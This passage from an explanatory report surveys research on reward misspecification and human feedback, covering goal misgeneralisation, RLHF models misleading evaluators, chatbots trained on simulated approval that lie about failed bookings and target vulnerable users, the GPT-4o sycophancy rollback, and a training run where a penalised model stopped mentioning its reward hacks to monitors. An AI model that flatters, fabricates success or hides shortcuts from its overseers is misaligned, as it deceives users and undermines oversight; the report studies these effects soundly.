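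The reward model ranked such attempts correctly when they resembled those in its data, even placing an arm that only folded below one that reached the target. Training the policy then produced movements far outside that data, where a weak correlation with speed could outweigh everything else. Tien and colleagues found that reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons sometimes led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%, so a developer can't choose between reward models by held-out accuracy alone.

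Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, which had misused a relevant input. Hiding a relevant input did the most damage. When the reward model received no information about the food, the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model received all the inputs. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the reward model needed that information to learn the objective, but the robot didn't need it to carry out the task.

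Fresh feedback didn't fix the problem here. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten attempts from the latest policy, added comparisons involving them and continued training, but the behaviour was still poor after 50 rounds. They describe this test as preliminary. Wolf and colleagues, who got a more encouraging result, trained a new reward model from scratch in each round, whereas Tien and colleagues kept adjusting the old one. Nobody has shown that this explains the different results.

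### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The reward model was wrong in the robot tasks, but a learner can also acquire the wrong goal from a reward that is always correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a learner on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

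The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character dodged the enemies as skilfully as before, but it usually ran past the coin and continued to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in every training level, just as two rules had fitted every press by the table-clearing robot's owner. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different objective. They consider it more dangerous than incompetence because a skilled learner can do much more in pursuit of the wrong objective.

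Describing the learned behaviour as "go right" is itself an interpretation. To test it against "go to the wall at the end", the researchers made the wall permeable, and the character ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. Yet the part of the learner that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts of the program had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so the program as a whole may not have had a single goal.

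The training levels varied in layout and enemies but not in the coin's position, the one thing that separated the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the learner go for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the learner to find it anywhere.

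Other tasks needed more variation in training. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues widened the area around the top right corner where the cheese could appear, and the mouse kept heading for the corner until that area was quite large. In another maze, a learner was trained to reach a yellow line, but its training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

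A learner might detect such an ambiguity when it reaches new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a learner that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward there, and generalised to pursuing the coin. It needed access to those levels, so the method helps only after the unfamiliar situation has arrived.

Language models can also generalise too broadly from their training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice or ways of cheating on a task, then behaves badly in many unrelated areas. Examples of unpopular taste in art and design have had the same effect, and further training on harmless data can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Tests limited to the subject of the further training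 would miss these effects.

### Evaluators misled by the models they judge

Simulated labellers can't show whether a policy that exploits a reward model also fools people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

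The researchers used RLHF to train one model to write programs and two to answer questions. One question-answering model learned from a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, and the other from a reward model trained on judgements of this task. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because people had tended to write a couple of simple tests themselves.

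Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew the programming language Python had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced what they saw. The models' accuracy barely changed with training, but people's judgements did:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
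|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model's task-specific training, readers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance because there were only two possible answers. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so the errors weren't due to laziness. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their fabricated evidence was more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test that the students wrote.

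Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the original experiment used ordinary RLHF. They inspected the code and found that it cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500 before the model read them in training. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. Because both the model and the reward models usually lacked the information needed to identify the right answer, training could improve little besides the persuasiveness of the model's arguments.

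Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, first unchanged and then with full passages. Accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment, but with full passages it rose from 49% to 72%. Because they had also switched to a newer language model, they ran a further test of the new model without the full passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text had prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward model's score rose, so the original decline must have depended partly on something else.

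Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. This is true of many evaluators, and the theory of partial observation predicts trouble in such cases. But their paper had presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention the cuts.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people approved more wrong answers after this training still holds. That finding is good evidence of what happens when training rewards arguments the judge can't check, but weak evidence about RLHF with a well-informed judge. The programming result is less affected. In that experiment, the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics didn't retrain the model. Wen and colleagues also report that models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when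 the models were wrong.

### Training on simulated users' approval

Carroll, one of the critics, had also co-led an experiment that found manipulation under a different kind of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. They started from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

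In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when they were told about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. In a therapy scenario, where users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, it learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

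Few real people would approve of a therapy chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues made only a minority of the simulated users reward it. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and to encourage only them. Making these users rare offers little protection, because a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can encourage the 2% without losing approval from the rest. The effect persisted when the users' descriptions no longer called them gullible, so the chatbot could use subtler cues.

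Such targeting is also hard to detect. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible.

The researchers tried two kinds of remedy:

- **Adding safety examples:** even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. The chatbot did score better on the safety tests, which could mislead a developer who relies on them.
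- **Filtering out bad conversations:** another language model removed those it judged harmful before each round. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and talked users out of travelling instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a chatbot can learn a manipulative strategy without anyone demonstrating one, provided that some users reward it and the chatbot can identify them. It can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour, because the researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble, including one they call unrealistic, in which users are always glad to have followed harmful advice.

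### Simulated teachers and real people

A simulated teacher differs from a person in more than how often it makes careless mistakes. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with random errors that changed about a third of the labels. Two labellers with that error rate would agree on between 55% and 66% of pairs, a range that includes the 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers. The slow growth with more data looked almost the same, so random errors don't seem to be what the simulations are missing.

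People's mistakes can also be biased in the same direction. In Wen and colleagues' study, between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors when judging the trained model than when judging the original. Adding more evaluators of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias. Gao's gold model can't reveal it either, because the model learned from people's comparisons and may share their blind spots. A policy that exploits those blind spots would also get a high gold score.

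People also learn from consequences, but most of these simulations end before the consequences occur. The simulated traveller approved of a booking that didn't exist, and the conversation ended. A real traveller would find out at the airport and might never trust the chatbot again, which could make the lie less rewarding if the developer's training data included her next conversation. But someone who receives bad health advice may never find out that it was bad, and her thumbs-up would stay in the data.

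## Evidence from systems in public use

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues had simulated. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

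### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data, among other changes.

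Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight $w$ and the ratings have the rest, the totals are

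$$\text{frank} = 0.2 + 0.8w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering} = 0.9 - 0.5w$$

The frank reply wins as long as $w$ is above about 0.54. Suppose that $w$ starts at 0.7 and that three separate changes each reduce it by 0.07. The frank reply still wins after any one or two of these changes, so a team that tested each change alone would find nothing wrong. But all three together reduce $w$ to 0.49, and the flattering reply then wins by 0.655 to 0.592.

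OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. That is weak evidence that the model was working as intended, because a model trained to win users' approval should do well in a trial that measures approval.

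Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model and know the Model Spec well, warned that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. It then promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and might let volunteers try some models early.

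OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement that Willison, a software developer and blogger, quoted at the time. Like the simulated traveller with the non-existent booking, a user can give a thumbs-up to encouragement to quit her job long before she knows how quitting turned out.

OpenAI, the only party that knows how it trained the model, blamed the flattery on the combination of changes. Its account doesn't describe an otherwise identical version trained without the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery that signal caused. Fortune (2025) reported a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could have caused the flattery.

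OpenAI expected its Sunday-night change to the system prompt to remove much of the harm, which shows that the prompt mattered. But instructions can also suppress a habit that came from training, so the fix doesn't show where the habit came from. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Assistants were sycophantic before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.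 When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most robust.

To test whether human feedback could be responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3% of new pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model did about as well, so the labels captured most of what could be predicted.

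Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the best one. No single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. Given a correction and a well-written reply that confirmed a user's mistake, people and reward models tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

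As Sharma and colleagues optimised replies harder against the reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then prompted the same reward model with a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Using this version to pick the best of several replies produced more truthful answers. The reward model could therefore distinguish truthful replies better than its ordinary scores indicated.

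A difficulty with all these measurements is that users are often right, and agreeing with a correct statement isn't flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. They had a language model grade replies this way, and its grades matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

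They applied the grader to three sets of human comparisons. One was the Anthropic data that Sharma and his co-authors had used. Another, Chatbot Arena, contains votes by members of the public, and the third, Community Alignment, contains choices by people in five countries. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one:

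| Comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the Anthropic data, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user had the facts right. This weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they like flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference was strongest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, where an honest opinion would have been most useful. The three groups differed in both who was judging and what researchers asked them to do, so the table can't show which of these caused the difference.

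Preferences that are reasonable in every case can still teach a reward model the wrong lesson. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if most users in the data are right, the model may learn that agreement is good in general. Overoptimisation could then turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one.

The same researchers found that a model can also become sycophantic without any human ratings. They wrote grading instructions for an AI judge that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and trained a small language model on its scores. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with the same values played down. The researchers had chosen these values as likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

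The largest effect came after training, when the researchers gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages with and without a profile of the user placed just before each message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Conversations that revealed someone else's personality also raised it, while a long analytical text with no personal relevance lowered it slightly. Because the messages were identical, the added context must have caused the difference. Memory is therefore a plausible contributor to GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

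*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) also found that six models were more sycophantic when the user sounded more committed to a view. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired. Teaching it to work out how it would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy almost to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. A remedy like this can reduce sycophancy without changing the feedback that helped produce it.

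### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) say that Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. As an example of why, they describe what happened when developers at the company accidentally penalised a model for mentioning plans to reward hack.

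The model can avoid such a penalty by working honestly or by taking a shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, honest work passes 60% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and mentioning a shortcut loses 0.5 points. An openly planned shortcut then earns 0.5 points, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1. The penalty makes honest work score higher than an open shortcut, but training will favour the unmentioned shortcut over both. Similarly, Lang and colleagues' software assistant gained by hiding its errors because its evaluator could respond only to what was in the log.

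*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that contributed to no released model. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

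The last two percentages are shares of the hacks, so they don't show how many hacks there were. If hacks increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. In that case, a developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a drop of about a tenth while the total rose by about a quarter. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have been even more reassured.

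Google, unlike OpenAI, had a similar run for comparison, in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning its shortcuts, though it comes from two runs. It is much less clear that the penalty made the model take more shortcuts. A learner rewarded for passing tests may find more ways to cheat because it gets more practice, and the steady level of mentions in the comparison run can't rule that out.

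Training made some kinds of text less likely but still rewarded the shortcuts. That is enough to produce the result, so the figures also do not show that the model intended to conceal anything. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that when breaking a rule still increases expected reward after penalties, further training can make a model better at evading its monitor.

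Before the penalty, almost nine in ten hacks appeared in the reasoning, so developers could have used it to find and repair the flawed tests. Those repairs would have stopped the shortcuts from earning reward, whereas penalizing the reasoning mainly hides the evidence that a test needs repair.

### Viewers who don't mean to teach

Someone who presses thumbs-up in ChatGPT knows that she is giving feedback. A person who clicks on a YouTube video of a motorway pile-up may only be curious, but the recommender system can treat her click as evidence that she wants more like it. The system learns this way from millions of people, almost none of whom think of themselves as teachers. Their clicks also show only which of the offered videos they picked, and nothing about the videos they were never shown.

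YouTube has buttons for deliberate feedback. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, tested four of them with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube the signal for one of the four buttons, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, or sent nothing if the volunteer was in the control group.

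The researchers then checked how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected ones. People judged the similarity of a sample of pairs, and a program trained on their judgements handled the rest of more than 500 million recommendations. Compared with the control group, each signal prevented this share of the unwanted recommendations:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
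|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Random assignment and a control group make this study better evidence of cause than anything published about GPT-4o. The volunteers may have been unusually unhappy with their recommendations, but that applies equally to every group. The most effective signal was also the least ambiguous, since it specifies the channel to remove, while "Not interested" could refer to the video, its maker, the whole topic or the viewer's mood at the time.

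A low figure is possible even if the system learned what the viewer wanted. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. The study counted recommendations of similar videos from other channels as failures, but YouTube intends at least some of them. The buttons served YouTube's objective, which differed from the volunteers'.

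*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), a later audit, got a very different result for "Not interested", the weakest button in the earlier findings. The audit used programs that posed as viewers. Each program watched videos on one topic until the topic filled more of its home page, then repeatedly tried to remove it by a single method. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page on average. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a video.

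The 11% and 88% figures measure different things. The programs pressed the button repeatedly about one topic and watched nothing in between that contradicted it. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as usual, so their clicks could easily have outweighed an occasional press. YouTube may also have changed its system between the studies. Together, the studies suggest that the button can teach the recommender a good deal if someone uses it more persistently than most people would. In a survey of 300 American adults for the same audit, 44% didn't know the button existed.

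### What people click and what they say they want

Neither study tested whether learning from clicks leads a recommender away from what people want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did so on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected tweets from the timelines of 806 users. Twitter's algorithm had chosen some of the tweets, largely by predicting what the user would click, like or share. The others were the latest from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about the tweets, including whether they wanted to see them.

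Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's choices made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred its choices to the latest tweets overall, but not when the tweets were political. Learning from engagement therefore served these users reasonably well overall but poorly on political tweets.

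Each user rated both sets of tweets, so differences between users can't explain the result. But the study compared two complete ways of filling a timeline, and the algorithm also added tweets from accounts that people didn't follow. We therefore can't tell how much of the anger came from learning from clicks and how much from other parts of the system. The study also recorded only what people said about single tweets on one occasion, so we don't know from it whether months of such a timeline change what people want, as happened to Bob and his conspiracy theories.

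The researchers also found that ranking the same tweets by users' stated preferences would have reduced anger and hostility, but would also have shown users fewer tweets from the other side of politics, because people tended to say they wanted to see tweets they agreed with. A user who values hearing from her opponents may still rate each of their tweets as one she would rather not have seen, and a recommender that learns from those ratings would gradually remove them all.
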